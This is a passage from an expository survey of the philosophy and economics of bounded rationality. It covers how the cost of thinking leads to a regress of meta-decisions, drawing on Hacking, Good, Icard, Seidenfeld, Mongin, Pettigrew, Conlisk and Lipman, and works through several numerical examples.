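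One response is that the cost of thinking is outside the theory's scope. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, hold that the uncertainty it deals with should come from a lack of empirical knowledge, not from limited powers of deduction. They therefore also give the idealised person unlimited computing power, though they admit that this is unrealistic. The circle example makes the division hard to maintain, because where the point will land is an empirical question but the right price for the ticket depends on pi, which has to be calculated.

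### Hacking's more realistic person

Two philosophers replied to Savage's talk in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. Shimony (1967), in "Amplifying Personal Probability Theory", praised his candour and called his questions difficult. Later work on the cost of thinking usually takes up the other reply, Ian Hacking's "Slightly more realistic personal probability".

Hacking gives up two closure conditions. The first requires a person who is certain of some premises to be certain of everything they imply. He points out that someone can know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q because they never put the two together. The second requires logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, which Hacking accepts only if the person knows they are equivalent. He replaces what is logically possible with what is possible for the person, meaning whatever they do not know to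 be false. Someone who has not computed the sixth decimal can then assign a probability of one tenth to each digit.

Calculation counts as a kind of learning, because it rules out possibilities, much as looking inside an envelope would. In the $10 bet on a remote digit, a blind guess was worth $1. If half an hour of work showed only that the digit was even, five candidates would remain and a guess would be worth $2.

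This freedom leaves the theory with far fewer grounds for criticising an agent. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what is left of the distinction between coherent and incoherent if each agent decides what counts as possible. A person who has not noticed that 3 × 17 = 51 could assign it a probability of 0.4 without breaking any rule. People who do notice a contradiction still have to repair it, so they can still check their decisions against the postulates, as Savage proposed. But the postulates can no longer show that someone has overlooked a consequence.

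Hacking's main example is a scientist whose probability model is too complicated to solve exactly in a reasonable time. The scientist can instead run a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random cases on a computer and counts how often each result comes up. This gives an approximate answer sooner. It may also be worth spending a little time working out whether an exact solution is feasible.

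Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, presents this as a numerical decision problem. A forecaster must report whether a road will be icy, and ice and no ice are equally likely. Reporting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if not. Reporting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if not. Without further thought, the forecaster should report ice, which has an expected value of −2.5.

A simulation costs 2.5 and makes the forecaster's report right three times in four. Half the time the simulation indicates ice, and the report is then worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. Otherwise the report is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. The average is 3.75, or 1.25 after subtracting the cost of the simulation. An exact calculation also costs 2.5 and makes the report right nine times in ten, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of finishing. The forecaster can find out in advance, at a cost of 1, whether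 the calculation will finish, and run the simulation instead if it won't.

| What the forecaster does first | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Reports ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempts the exact calculation, and reports ice if it fails | −0.4 |
| Simulates | 1.25 |
| Checks whether the exact calculation will finish | 2.35 |

Checking first is best, so a level 2 inquiry is worth its price here. (Icard prints −1.125 for simulating and 0.825 for checking. These come from an arithmetical slip, which makes simulating look worse than attempting the exact calculation but leaves checking on top.)

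### Good's type II rationality

The British statistician I. J. Good had a more general account of how thinking changes probabilities. He called probabilities dynamic if thinking can change them without new evidence. Icard gives the example of choosing between two highways. A driver who has to choose immediately will pick more or less at random. With a few minutes to think, the driver can remember that one has roadworks or is usually crowded on a Friday, and will prefer the other. The driver already knew these facts but had not yet considered them in making the choice.

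Good called an agent type I rational if it maximises expected utility, and type II rational if it does so with an allowance for the cost of thinking and calculating. Savage asked about this kind of allowance. A type II rational agent can leave a known inconsistency in its beliefs if removing it would take more effort than it is likely to save. To make the allowance, an agent needs some way of comparing the benefit of a thought with its cost.

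Good's theorem on the value of information, published in 1967, provides one. Suppose an agent can learn which of several results e is true before choosing an act a. Then

Σ p(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a),

where each maximum is over the available acts and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an act once the agent has learned e. The left side is what the agent expects if it learns the result first, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses now. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the result and take the act it would have taken anyway. It is larger only if some result would change the agent's choice for the better. Free information is therefore never worth refusing.

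Icard's example of a traveller at a station shows how to weigh the value of information against the delay in getting it. Two trains are about to leave, and only one goes to the right town. Suppose (the numbers are not Icard's) that arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 6, and missing the appointment 0. If the trains seem equally likely to be the right one, guessing is worth 5 on average. An instant look at the timetable would raise this to 10, so the information is worth 5. But the timetable is upstairs, and by the time the traveller has read it, both trains will have left and the next will arrive late. Arriving late loses 4 of the 5 gained, so looking is still better than guessing by 1. If the traveller is 70 per cent sure of one train, guessing is worth 7 and the information only 3, which is less than the 4 lost by arriving late, so the traveller should board that train without looking.

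When information has a cost, getting more of it can leave the agent worse off, so the theorem becomes a test of whether the expected improvement in the choice exceeds the cost. According to Icard, Good's insight was that this test applies to thinking as well as to looking things up. Thought alone can improve the choice of an agent with dynamic probabilities, but never that of a logically omniscient agent.

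The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Icard cites work by Kadane and others on agents who would rationally pay to avoid information, including some whose probabilities add up only for finitely many events. Savage's postulates allow such probabilities, so the theorem can fail within his own theory. In some games, too, a player does worse because the others know what the player has learned.

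Another condition is that the agent's present estimate of an act's value must equal the average of the estimates it may have after thinking. Someone who is sure that an hour's thought would make a job offer look better should raise their opinion of it now. This follows from the rules of probability for ordinary evidence, but it is an additional assumption for thinking, since a person who has not yet done a calculation may also misjudge what it is likely to show. Icard notes that computer programs that estimate the value of their own computations routinely violate the condition, though their estimates are often close enough to be useful.

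### Learning the sixth decimal of pi

Good's test requires probabilities for mathematical statements, and it is still unclear what rules those probabilities should obey. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane discussed this problem in "What kind of uncertainty is that?" (2012) and again in 2019. They compare three strategies and prefer one that treats the statistician's probabilities as incoherent.

Several authors have weakened the closure conditions less drastically than Hacking. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed that a person need only be certain of truths that depend on how "and", "or" and "not" combine simpler statements, and can treat everything else, including arithmetic, as unanalysed. In 2004 Haim Gaifman restricted the rules of inference so that equivalent statements do not automatically get the same probability. De Finetti required a price only for sums and multiples of quantities the person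 has already priced, not for every event that can be described in terms of them.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's actual lapses do not follow any of these boundaries. A statistician may be certain of Pythagoras' theorem and yet fail to see that a long combination of "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. Garber's rule is wrong about this person on both counts, because it requires certainty about the combination but not about the theorem. Checking such combinations is also intractable if, as is usually assumed, P and NP differ, so obeying Garber's rule would still take extraordinary powers. They also object that these proposals include no decision theory, and so do not explain how to act on the altered probabilities. Icard's treatment of the forecaster partly answers this objection by treating a calculation as a costly experiment, but it takes as given the probabilities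 of what each calculation will show.

A different strategy keeps the ordinary rules of probability but limits what the statistician is told. Good had imagined a Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data but reports only what the statistician has asked for. In the circle example, the Stooge picks random points in a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin, whose inscribed square has corners at (±1, ±1). The Stooge tells her whether each point landed in a certain region, but not that the region is the square. To her, these are independent trials with an unknown chance θ of success, so she can coherently start by treating every value of θ as equally likely and learn from the results in the normal way.

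After 10^16 points, she has a success rate of 0.63661977236 and is more than 99.9 per cent sure that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π. Every value in that range implies that the sixth decimal of pi is 2, so the Stooge can report that she is almost certain of the digit. At a billion points a second, the sampling would take nearly four months, so nobody would compute pi this way. The example is meant to show that coherent probabilities can lead to a mathematical fact.

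They do so only because she does not know what she is estimating. If she knew that the region was the square, coherence would require her to set θ at exactly 2/π from the start. She also ignores the principle of total evidence, which requires people to use everything they know. Seidenfeld and his co-authors ask how she could state what she does and does not know about pi precisely enough for the Stooge to choose a suitable substitute for the digit. Somebody also has to know that the region is the square to check whether each point is inside it, so a person working alone would have to both know and not know this.

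Their preferred strategy accepts that someone who gives the digit 2 a probability of one tenth is incoherent, and asks by how much. Rounding a set of probabilities to two decimal places can make them incoherent, and so can rounding to ten places, but the second fault is much smaller. To measure the fault, they divide the loss that a gambler can guarantee by a measure of the money at stake:

degree of incoherence = guaranteed loss / stake.

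Suppose a bookie pays 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets on three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen and pay $1. He spends $1.50 and gets $1 back, so he is sure to lose 50 cents. His degree of incoherence is this sure loss divided by his stake. If the stake is the sum of the most he could lose on each ticket, the degree is 0.50/1.50, or one third. For a single mathematical statement, they prefer to divide the loss by the size of the bet. A probability of 0.1 for the true statement that the digit is 2 then has a degree of 0.9, and raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the degree to 0.5.

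Calculation can then aim to reduce incoherence. Seidenfeld and his co-authors prove that people whose probabilities are already incoherent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, without becoming more incoherent. In the circle example, the statistician can now know that the region is the square, start with incoherent probabilities for the possible values of 2/π, and sample points herself. As the sample grows, her estimate almost surely approaches 2/π and her degree of incoherence approaches zero.

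However, the result describes the long run, and a person deciding whether to think needs to know about the next step. The degree of incoherence is little help with that, because the statistician would have to know whether a mathematical statement was true to know how far her probability for it was from the truth.

### Does deciding whether to think have a price too?

Hacking knew that allowing for the cost of thinking might start a regress, but he did not find this paradoxical. He wrote that one can count the cost of any number of levels, but "you have to disregard the cost of thinking out the ultimate meta-decision". For example, a programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding to simulate, when the computing itself will take hours. Practical estimates of cost are only accurate to one or two per cent, and ten minutes is within that margin for a computation of about ten hours.

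Icard accepts this for the programmer but asks how anyone knows that the last cost is small enough to ignore. In the planning problems that Lin and co-authors studied, deciding optimally when to stop planning took more computation than the planning itself, so rounding it off would mean ignoring most of the computation. Even where it is negligible, an agent that ignores it needs some reason to believe that it is negligible. Hacking's rule is sensible in practice, but it doesn't explain why following such a rule is rational, which is the question the regress raised.

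Good's standard leaves a similar gap. It requires an agent to allow for the cost of thinking, but working out the right allowance takes more thinking. In the forecaster's problem, it follows mathematically from the probabilities and costs that checking first is worth 2.35 and is the best policy. But an agent that can be unsure of a digit of pi can be unsure of this too. Icard's slip shows that even a careful theorist can get such a calculation wrong in a problem with only a few options. A theory that lets the agent be unsure of pi's digits but assumes it knows how much every calculation is worth has moved the assumption of logical omniscience from level 0 to level 1.

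Icard gives another argument against relying on the theory everywhere, and this one does not use a regress. Three claims can't all be true: an agent can consult the theory in every decision, consulting it is a form of deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends not deliberating at all, as when a driver is approaching a fork at high speed. Icard rejects the first. An observer can still use the theory afterwards to judge that the driver was right to turn without thinking.

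An agent can nevertheless do better by first thinking about how much to think. Icard simulated agents that faced random decisions worth up to 100 units and could draw samples from a model of the situation before choosing. Each sample took an average of 1.5 units off the agent's payoff. The best agent that always drew the same number of samples drew two or three and averaged 67.4. Another agent first used a simple rule that set the number of samples according to the size of the deduction, from 15 when it was small to one when it was large. This agent averaged 68.5, even with the deduction for an extra sample each time it applied the rule. But the simulation made no deduction for finding the rule, which Icard had written for the agent, or for deciding to use one.

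Seidenfeld and his co-authors assign no cost to the statistician's samples, so their account doesn't address this problem. Of the proposals discussed here, Icard's comes closest to blocking the regress. He proposes an agent with a monitor that runs before every step and has only two outputs, think or act. The monitor relies on a few cues that take little computation, such as how much is at stake compared with the cost of thinking. If the output is "think", the agent may consider the decision itself or how to think about it, at any level, and then the monitor runs again.

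The agent does not choose to run the monitor, any more than a person chooses to blink at a sudden movement. Icard thus rejects premise 4, which requires the agent to choose every procedure rationally. This stops the regress for an agent that has a reliable monitor, provided that running it takes almost no time or effort. The agent cannot tell from this whether its monitor is reliable, and trying to find out would take more thought. Icard expected such agents to do well but left testing them to later work.

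## Does each new level overturn the choice below it?

Icard stops the regress with the monitor, denying that an agent must choose every procedure it uses. Another approach is to accept the whole series of levels and ask whether it does any harm. If the choice is the same at every level, an agent loses nothing by ignoring the higher ones.

### Harmful and harmless regresses

In 1949 Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the belief that an act is intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it. Planning can also be shrewd or silly, so on this view shrewd planning is shrewd only because of earlier shrewd planning about how to plan, and so on. Ryle thought this endless series reduced the theory to absurdity.

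Mongin replies that Ryle's argument would refute every existing theory of rational choice, because they all trace the rationality of an act to the reasoning behind it. Some endless series are also harmless. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that, and so on. Nobody rejects this assumption on the grounds that the list never ends, and Mongin points out that common knowledge also has a finite definition. Similarly, game theorists call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to a strategy that is itself a best reply to another, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, rock is the best reply to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock, so the series repeats forever. But one can also say, without any series, that each move is the best reply to one of the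 others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two regresses that have the same structure but are not equally troubling. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, which troubles hardly anyone. If every event is caused by an earlier event, there are infinitely many past events. This is troubling because the evidence suggests that time has a finite past, and perhaps that it cannot be divided without limit. Whether a regress is a problem can also depend on what the theory is for. If each step in explaining a notion uses that same notion, the explanation is useless to someone who doesn't already understand the notion, even if every step is true.

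Whether Savage's regress is a problem similarly depends on the purpose of the theory. If expected utility is only a standard for judging choices, it does no harm that there is always more to judge, such as methods, and methods for choosing methods. The regress is a problem if the theory is a set of instructions that an agent must finish before acting.

Mongin treats the regress as a sequence of recommendations, one for each level. He counts it as harmless if the sequence becomes stationary, meaning that the recommendation stays the same from some level on. He mentions a looser test, which only requires the recommendations to approach a limit, but finds it less plausible for decisions.

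Passing the test would not refute premise 4, which requires a rational choice at each higher level before the agent acts. An agent that had to work through every level would never act, even if all the levels agreed. But if they agreed, it would be hard to see why the agent should have to work through them.

### The firm and its programmers

To apply the test, Mongin uses a model that he simplified from joint work with the economist Bernard Walliser, published in 1988. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of acts, and a utility U(e, d) for taking act d in state e. A rule assigns an act to each state. At level 1, the agent looks for the rule r₁* that selects the best act in every state:

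U(e, r₁*(e)) = max U(e, d), taken over all acts d.

Running a rule r₁ in state e has a cost, C₁(e, r₁), which level 1 ignores. Level 2 takes it into account. Here the agent looks for a rule r₂* that assigns to each state not an act but a level 1 rule, the one that maximises

U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁).

Running r₂* also uses resources, which level 2 leaves out and level 3 includes. Each level includes the resources used by the rules below it but not those used by its own rule.

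In Mongin's illustration, the agent is a firm whose only input is labour. The state is the wage rate and the utility is the firm's profit. The firm employs programmers to work out how much to produce, and pays them the same wage. Level 1 leaves the programmers' pay out of the profit calculation. Level 2 deducts it, which may change the answer. But someone has to do the level 2 calculation too, and their pay is counted only at level 3.

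The model includes the cost of calculating but not the cost of gathering the information needed to set up the problem. It also assumes that the firm optimises at every level. Mongin thinks a higher level could use a method other than optimising, but that this would be much harder to analyse.

Whether the regress converges depends on the costs. Mongin considers the case where, other things being equal, a rule with more distinct outputs costs more. A constant rule, which has the same output in every state, is then the least costly kind. He concludes that the regress does not converge in any state unless r₁* is constant.

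Suppose that r₁* selects different acts in different states. In any one state, the agent could get the same act with less thinking from a constant rule that always selects it. Level 2 therefore replaces r₁* with a constant rule for each state. But these constant rules differ from state to state, so r₂* is not constant either. Level 3 replaces it for the same reason, and the same happens at every later level.

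### What changes from level to level

An example with invented figures illustrates this result. Suppose wages are either low or high, and the firm can run one shift or two. It earns 10 if it runs two shifts when wages are low or one when they are high, and nothing otherwise. At every level, a rule costs 1 for each distinct output.

At level 1, the best rule matches the number of shifts to the wage and earns 10 in either state. It has two outputs, so it costs 2 and is worth 10 − 2 = 8 at level 2. When wages are low, the rule "always run two shifts" also earns 10 but has only one output, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. When wages are high, "always run one shift" is worth 9 for the same reason. The best level 2 rule therefore adopts "always run two shifts" when wages are low and "always run one shift" when they are high.

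That rule has two outputs, so it costs 2 as well. At level 3, keeping it would leave 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 when wages are low. A rule that always adopts "always run two shifts" would leave 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so it is the better choice at level 3.

| Level | What the best rule selects when wages are low | Value before paying for that rule | Value after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two shifts | 10 | 8 |
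| 2 | "Always run two shifts" | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | "Always adopt the level 2 entry" | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | "Always adopt the level 3 entry" | 7 | 5 |

The firm runs two shifts at every level, and only the rule it uses to choose changes. This regress is therefore harmless from the start if the test is whether the act settles. But Mongin's proof applies the test to procedures, and here the procedure never settles.

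The cost also moves up a level each time. A constant rule is the same at every wage, so another rule has to respond to the wage, and that rule has two outputs and costs 2. Level 2 seems to save money only because the cost of this other rule is left out. After paying for everything, the firm nets 8 with one level and 7 with two, and with nine levels it has spent the whole prize. The matching rule rejected at level 2 was the cheapest complete method.

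This weakens the argument considerably. Mongin wants to show that optimising can be irrational, but in this case it leads to the right act at every level. The apparent gain from each change of rule comes from incomplete accounting. He could reply that an optimiser still never finds a procedure that meets its own standard at the next level up. How much that matters depends on whether a fault in the deliberation is also a fault in the act. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) responds to the regress with what he calls level separation, which assesses the deliberation and the act separately.

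Higher levels can change the act if the costs are uneven. Suppose "always run two shifts" still costs 1, but "always run one shift" costs 12 and any rule with both outputs costs 13. When wages are high, the matching rule is worth 10 − 13 = −3, always running one shift is worth −2, and always running two shifts is worth −1. The best choice at level 2 is therefore two shifts whatever the wage, although at level 1 it was one shift when wages are high.

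These costs satisfy Mongin's assumption, since the rules with two outputs still cost the most. Yet the series now settles. The level 2 rule has the same output in both states, so if constant rules at higher levels all cost the same, nothing is gained by replacing it at a later level. Mongin's proof therefore also requires rules with the same number of outputs to cost about the same. He may intend the phrase "ceteris paribus" to cover this. Where the requirement holds, as in the table, his argument changes which rule is chosen but never changes the act.

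The act can keep changing for ever only if the differences in cost at each new level are large enough to reverse the previous choice. Suppose the best act is ahead by 3 after some level, and the costs of any two rules differ by at most 1 at the next level, ½ at the one after, then ¼, and so on. The remaining differences add up to at most 2, so no higher level can change the act. As with the digit of pi, an agent may not know that the differences shrink like this.

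### Reflective coherence

Mongin calls an application of a decision principle reflectively coherent if judging that application by the same principle gives the same verdict. Spending $14 on computation to win $10 in the bet on pi fails this test, because naming the computed digit maximizes expected utility but computing it does not.

He defends the test by comparing it to one in ethics. Someone who promotes tolerance by killing the intolerant uses means that seem effective but undermine the end. Similarly, he thinks an agent should check that its principle of choice is consistent with how it uses that principle. If the two conflict, the agent has a good reason to give up the principle in those circumstances.

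In the example of the shifts, the principle gives the same verdict about the act at every level but different verdicts about the rule, so whether a new level overturns the choice below it again depends on which of these counts as the verdict.

Some defenders of optimising say that reflective coherence is irrelevant. Mongin concedes that it may be irrelevant to how well the theory predicts what people do. But he is asking whether it is rational to optimise, and he doesn't see how a theory of rational choice can exempt its own use from judgment.

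Others accept that it is relevant but say it can't be decided, because people reason at only finitely many levels and at some point can no longer say what the options or their costs are. Mongin replies that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if each is quick enough. For example, the first could take half a second, the next a quarter, and so on. This is his weakest point, because there is little reason to think that people's reasoning speeds up like this. Speed would not help the firm either, since every level costs it at least 1 and an endless series would cost more than any prize.

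His better reply concerns the theorist. Suppose an economist says that people optimise up to level n and no further. If their choices are not optimal above level n, the economist's theory is not really an optimising theory. If their choices are optimal there without their knowing it, the economist has to assume that costs exist at those levels, and so still has to deal with the regress.

Mongin calls his result an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and says it works only if the burden of proof is on those who think optimising is rational. He claims only that optimising is sometimes irrational, so the levels could still agree in some cases.

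### Would expected utility theory choose itself?

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) reach a result more favourable to expected utility in *Choosing How to Choose*. They imagine an agent that must choose a picking strategy before it knows which decision it will face, as it might when leaving instructions for a stockbroker. A picking strategy selects one option from every possible decision problem, and its value depends on the options it picks. A decision theory is self-undermining if using it to choose among strategies rules out picking as the theory recommends, and self-recommending otherwise.

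Theories that give extra weight to risk can fail this test. Suppose an agent has an 11 per cent chance of being offered a choice between a safe £1 million and a gamble that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If the offer doesn't come, the agent gets £1 million anyway. Telling the broker in advance to play safe guarantees £1 million. Telling the broker to gamble gives a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people prefer the guarantee, even if they would gamble once the offer came. Under a theory that endorses both preferences, the agent should gamble if the offer comes but should tell the broker beforehand to play safe.

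Under expected utility theory, the two choices cannot both be right. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, £1 million has utility 1 and £5 million has utility v. When the offer comes, the gamble is better if (10/11)v is more than 1. Beforehand, instructing the broker to gamble is better if 0.10v + 0.89 is more than 1. Both conditions hold exactly when v is more than 1.1, so the same choice is always better at both times.

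Pettigrew and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the agent's choices do not affect the state of the world. A strategy's expected utility is an average over the problems that the agent may face. A strategy that maximises expected utility in each problem therefore does at least as well overall as any other. Any strategy that does equally well must also maximise expected utility in each problem, except perhaps in those that the agent is certain not to face.

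The proof assumes that using a strategy costs nothing. An earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), explicitly assumes that an agent using a theory will pick an option the theory permits, and sets aside theories too demanding for the agent to use.

The example of the shifts shows what happens with a cost. Treat the two wages as two decision problems that the firm is equally likely to face, and let it choose a rule before it knows which. The matching rule is the one that maximises expected utility in each problem. If rules are free, it is worth 10, and a constant rule, which is right half the time, is worth 5. With the original costs of 2 and 1, they are worth 8 and 4, so expected utility theory still recommends its own strategy. (In Mongin's version it doesn't, because level 2 selects a separate rule for each wage without counting the cost of doing so.)

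Now suppose a match pays only 1. The matching rule is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and a constant rule is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The constant rule therefore has the higher expected utility, even though it picks the worse act half the time. Matching adds half the prize on average but costs 1 more, so it is worth using only if a match pays more than 2.

The result can therefore hold when the cost of thinking is small, but it does not hold for every cost. Pettigrew and colleagues would not call this self-undermining. They accept that it may be wrong to use the correct theory if using it is very costly, and object only to theories that are wrong to use by their own standard even when using them is free. Their result supports expected utility as a standard, but it does not show that an agent with limited time should try to apply it. The figures here also leave out the work the firm would have to do to compare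 the rules before choosing one.

### Stopping at the second level

Economists usually ignore the higher levels. In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), the economist John Conlisk surveyed research on bounded rationality, the study of decision makers with limited powers of reasoning. He found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, including Lipman's and the one by Mongin and Walliser.

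Conlisk writes P for a decision problem in which thinking is free, and F(P) for the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, and including that gives F(F(P)), and so on. He sees no reason to expect such sequences to converge often, or to expect the limit to describe a real decision maker if they do. He notes, however, that Lipman had discussed convergence for a related sequence.

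His practical advice is to study only the first two problems. P is the problem of finding the perfect decision, and F(P) is the problem of choosing how much effort to spend on approximating it. He finds both sensible, but thinks that asking how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend is "overly convoluted". He adds that economists have never gone further anyway.

In a simple case of F(P), with invented figures, an agent's rule of thumb takes no thought but gives a decision worth 16 units less than the perfect one. Each hour of thought halves this shortfall but uses up 3 units. The agent's total loss is 16 with no thought, 8 + 3 = 11 with one hour, 4 + 6 = 10 with two hours, and 2 + 9 = 11 with three. It should think for two hours and accept an imperfect decision. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called such decisions optimally imperfect in 1964.

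Conlisk sees that this brings the regress back. He shares Lipman's doubt about choosing the best procedure, and adds that F(P) is often more complicated than P. In the example, the agent would have to know how far its rule of thumb was from a perfect decision it had not found, and how fast thinking would close the gap. If working this out took another hour, the agent would lose 10 + 3 = 13 in all. It would have done better to think about the decision for one hour, or three, without asking how long was best.

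One possible defence of assuming that people spend the best amount of effort on a problem is that they learn to do so through experience. Conlisk thinks this works only under delicate conditions, since the best amount must stay the same from one problem to the next while the problems remain hard enough for thinking to be costly. If these conditions don't hold, he says, the assumption may be only a compromise made for convenience, though still a big improvement on ignoring the cost of thinking.

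Whether it is safe to stop at the second level depends on what the theorist wants to predict. In the original example of the shifts, a theorist who stops at level 1 already has the right act. With the uneven costs, stopping at level 1 gives the wrong number of shifts when wages are high, while stopping at level 2 gives the same number as every later level. A theorist who stops at level 2 is therefore assuming that differences in cost higher up are too small to change the act. That may often be true, but it needs evidence. Conlisk quotes the economist Leif Johansen, who accepted in 1977 that there is no final analysis of how far to go: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

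## Can one model contain every level at once?

Mongin and Conlisk take the levels one at a time and ask whether the series settles. Lipman asks whether a modeller can make a single list of everything the agent could do, including every way of thinking about what to do. If such a list exists, the agent chooses once from it, and no level remains above that choice.

Lipman gives the example of a choice between a sure $100 and a gamble that pays $200 unless a 500-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, a logically omniscient agent takes the gamble, but a real one may well take the $100. Lipman attributes limited rationality entirely to imperfect perception, not to a faulty way of choosing. The agent has a gut-level view of what it can do and how good each option is, and it takes the option that looks best.

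He argues that only whim could explain why an agent would take an option other than the one it sees as best. He cites Karl Popper, who observed that we try to explain even a lunatic's behaviour by supposing that it seemed best given some bizarre perception. Philosophers who believe in weakness of will would disagree, since they think people sometimes knowingly take the worse option. But those lapses do not come from the time and effort that thinking takes, so the regress does not depend on them.

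### Building the list

Savage's states are all logically consistent, so the number is not prime in any of them. To represent an agent who is unsure, the model must include another state in which the number is prime. The logician Hintikka called such states "impossible possible worlds" because they are logically impossible but possible as far as the agent knows. The agent rules them out by calculating, much as in Hacking's account.

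As with the digit of pi, the agent may not know how much work it would take to test the number, or how much work it would take to find that out. It could run the test immediately, or first find out how much work the test requires and skip it if that is too much. Lipman's construction covers all such plans in general terms.

1. Start with the acts, D₀, and a set S₀ of states that the agent cannot yet rule out. A utility function represents how good each act looks in each state.
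2. A computation assigns an output to every state. If it assigns "yes" to some states and "no" to the others, an agent that runs it and gets "yes" can rule out the "no" states.
3. A procedure is a branching plan. It starts with an act or a computation, and after each possible output of a computation it specifies an act or another computation. D₁ is the set of all procedures that use computations on S₀. It includes the original acts, which are procedures with no computation.
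4. The agent may be unsure about these procedures, for instance about what they cost. The modeller adds a new set of possibilities, S₁, to cover this, so that a state now specifies one item from S₀ and one from S₁.
5. The larger set of states allows new computations, which give a larger set of procedures, D₂, and so on.

| Set of options | What it adds | What the agent is then unsure of | States so far |
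|---|---|---|---|
| D₀ | Take the $100, or take the gamble | Whether the number is prime | 2 |
| D₁ | Test the number, then choose | What the test costs | 4 |
| D₂ | Find out what the test costs, then decide whether to run it | What finding out costs | 8 |

Lipman's only requirement for the agent's perceptions is that adding options must not change how good the earlier ones look. This is reasonable because it is the modeller who adds the options, and the agent already had a view of them.

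He is looking for a fixed point, a level at which going up another level adds nothing. At that level, the agent's options include every procedure that could reduce its uncertainty, and the states cover all its uncertainty about those options. A fixed point is easy to find for an agent that has no uncertainty or one that cannot calculate at all, but hard to find for an agent in between.

### Too many computations

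If every function of the states counts as a computation the agent can run, there is no fixed point. With two states, there are four computations that output "yes" or "no". With four states there are 16, and with eight there are 256. Computations also outnumber states when the set of states is infinite, because a set always has more subsets than members, and for each subset there is a computation that outputs "yes" in exactly those states. Each computation gives a procedure that runs it, so the procedures always outnumber the states too. Lipman asks how the states could then capture everything the agent might be unsure of about the procedures.

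The counting argument works only if, as Lipman assumes, new procedures always bring new uncertainty. An agent that knew the resources required for every computation would need only the original two states, however many procedures it had. Under Lipman's assumption, no complete model exists for an agent that can ask every possible question. This is one candidate for the paradox that Savage suspected but could not demonstrate.

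Lipman's remedy is to limit how many levels of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. Call the limit k. If k is 1 and there are ten yes-or-no uncertainties at ten levels, the model has 1,024 states but only 22 yes-or-no computations: two for each level and two with constant output. The limit can be much looser, because k can be a very large infinite number. One can even drop k and require only that the levels a computation draws on form a set. The fixed point may then involve collections too large to be sets, so interpreting it takes more care.

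### Why the finite levels are not enough

Suppose the modeller builds D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for every whole number and pools the results. Each procedure in the pool came from some finite level, so the pooled states describe the agent's uncertainty about it. But the pooled states also allow new procedures. One is to find out how much effort the test takes, but if finding that out would itself take a lot of effort, to check how much first, and to keep going up the levels until a check takes little effort. This procedure might need a check from any level, however high, so it doesn't belong to any finite level, although each of its steps does.

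Limiting the number of steps does not always remove the problem. For example, a procedure could run a computation that can output any whole number n, then ask a question from level n. This takes only two steps, but the possible questions come from every finite level.

A similar hierarchy in game theory does not have this difficulty. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 how to model players who have beliefs about some fact, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. In their model, the finite levels determine everything above them, because the probability of an event involving infinitely many levels is the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts.

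The value of a procedure need not be a limit in this way. Suppose the agent can take the $100 after any number of steps of thought, and the steps cost 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. Every procedure that stops leaves the agent with more than $99. If the procedure never stops, the agent spends a dollar on thinking and never takes the $100. So the agent's views of all the procedures that stop would not determine its view of the one that doesn't. Lipman could have assumed that perceptions always follow the limit, but he saw no good reason to.

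The finite levels are enough under stronger assumptions. One is that nothing new is uncertain after some level, but Lipman thinks this assumes away too much, because that uncertainty is what limits the agent's rationality. The finite levels are also enough if, together, each computation has finitely many possible outputs, each procedure has a maximum number of steps, and k is finite. A procedure then contains only finitely many computations, each drawing on finitely many levels. One of those levels is the highest, so the procedure already belongs to a finite level.

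Lipman accepts a limit on the number of steps when an agent has a deadline and each computation takes some minimum time. In other cases he finds such a limit artificial, because there is usually time for one more computation. People and computers do face deadlines, and their calculations have finitely many possible outputs, so the finite levels together are plausibly enough for them. One finite level might not be enough for every procedure, because different procedures may have different highest levels. If the agent could run only finitely many programs in total, as on the machines with limited memory and time discussed earlier, the list would stop growing at some finite level. The longer series that follows is for theorists who don't want to set such limits in advance.

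### Counting past the finite levels

Lipman continues the series by numbering the levels with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω. Limit ordinals, such as ω and ω + ω, have infinitely many ordinals below them but no immediate predecessor. At a limit ordinal, the modeller pools everything from the earlier levels; at other levels, the modeller adds procedures and states as before.

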